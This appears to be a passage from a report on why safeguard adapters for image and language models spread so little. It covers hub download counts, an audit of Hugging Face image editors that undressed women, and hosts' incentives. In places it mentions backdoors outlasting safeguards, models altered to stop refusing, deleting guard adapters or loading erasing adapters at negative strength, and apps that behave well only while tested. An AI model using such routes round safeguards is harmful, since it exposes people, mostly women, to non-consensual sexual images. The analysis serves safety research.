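All these repairs need someone who cares about safety, has the earlier weights and tests the result. Hobbyists who merge models to write stories or raise benchmark scores usually have no reason to do this. Backdoors such as PoisonLoRA's seem more durable than safeguards, probably because a backdoor only has to respond to one unusual input, while a safeguard has to work for every harmful request. This is a guess, because the experiments used different kinds of model.

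### What the download counts show

Comparing download counts for named safety adapters and popular capability adapters on the same hub would show how far safeguards lag behind, but published counts appear to cover only capability adapters. On 19 January 2025, none of Civitai's 30 most-downloaded adapters was a safeguard against sexual or violent pictures, while the "nudifying" LoRA among them had 363,060 downloads. DreamShaper and Realistic Vision, two of the checkpoints on which Lyu and colleagues tested SPMs, had 1.2 million and 1.6 million downloads by 2025, though checkpoints and adapters aren't directly comparable.

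Few shared adapters add safeguards. The public SPM collection for Stable Diffusion 1.x has 15 adapters. Ten erase characters or objects, mostly from cartoons and films; four erase art styles; and one erases nudity. By early 2026, in contrast, Hugging Face had thousands of language models altered to stop refusing requests.

However, download counts are a bad measure of how widely a safeguard is used. Civitai made its own merged SPM, so its use adds nothing to any download count, yet the file can affect every picture made with the site's generator. If Samsung put something like LoRA-Guard on its phones, millions of people would use it without visiting a hub. Companies also rarely publish details of their safeguards, since that could help people get around them. The low download counts therefore show that hobbyists seldom share safety adapters, but they are little evidence of how many pictures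 or conversations those adapters have checked.

People willingly install adapters that suppress what they don't want to see. EasyNegative, which keeps common drawing faults out of pictures, is the most downloaded of those 30.

### The audit of Hugging Face's image editors

A host's servers are the natural place for safeguards that users won't install themselves. Hugging Face runs about 1.5 million *Spaces*, small web apps that let people try a model in a browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin examined some of them for the research group AI Forensics in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026).

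The researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Of nearly 500 Spaces, 3% checked their output for explicit content, usually with a standard filter from Stable Diffusion. None checked users' prompts or uploaded pictures. Reading the code would miss any safeguard built into a model, so they also tested the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and used a plain six-word prompt to ask for a topless version. Seven of the nine models complied.

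Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% as sexual, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise someone in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About one in fifteen sexual requests targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person, so most targets were not celebrities. Some targets may have been AI-generated.

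The researchers call 73% a lower bound, because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. The figure could also be too high, because some people may have reworded and resent requests that returned errors. People with sexual requests may have been more persistent, since commercial editors would turn them away. The figure describes requests, so it doesn't mean that 73% of users wanted such pictures.

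The findings reached Congress within two days. In a letter of 30 July 2026, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), the committee's most senior Democrat, Senator Margaret Hassan, asked Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, how the company reviews a Space before it goes public and how many Spaces it had removed. She also asked for details of the company's reported statement to WIRED, which acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers but said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. She set a deadline of 20 August, but the company does not seem to have replied publicly.

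The company's claim is plausible because each Space runs its author's own code, so no single filter could read every prompt, as one can on Civitai's generator. But a host can test an app without watching its users. The web page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype from 5 August that automatically tried Spaces and found ones capable of making such pictures. The page gives no error rate, and an author could write an app that behaves well only while the host is testing it. Even so, such a test would have caught most of the nine editors, which needed only a short request.

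### Who has a reason to use a safeguard

Someone who runs a model at home gains little from most safeguards. A guard adapter slows the model down to block requests the user could choose not to make. It is also easy to remove, because LoRA-Guard leaves the chatbot unchanged, so anyone can delete the guard without losing anything. An erasing adapter might even have the opposite use, since loading it at a negative strength should push pictures towards the erased concept.

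Some users do want a nudity filter. A parent or school may want one on a shared computer, and so may someone who types "woman" into a popular checkpoint and keeps getting nudes. For them, a nudity SPM is useful in the same way as EasyNegative, and this usefulness is probably a safety adapter's best chance of spreading from user to user.

People who own adapters of their own likeness have a stronger interest in preventing misuse, because they are the ones harmed. But most likeness adapters on Civitai depicted someone other than their maker, so the makers lacked this motive. LoRAShield would help the people depicted only if the hub edited every upload, whether or not the uploader asked. The edit takes only 14 seconds a file, but the hub would have to decide which concepts to block, and some adapter makers would object or leave.

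Hosts and companies have more reason than users to add safeguards, because they answer to payment processors, regulators and the press. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the European Parliament has approved a ban, planned to apply from 2 December 2026, that covers AI systems without reasonable safeguards against non-consensual sexual images. This gives European services another reason. Hosts and companies can also enforce safeguards on their own servers, because a visitor to a website can't switch off an adapter there. But they can't enforce them on downloaded models. Civitai can apply SPMs whenever its servers generate a picture, yet a user who downloads the same checkpoint gets it without them.
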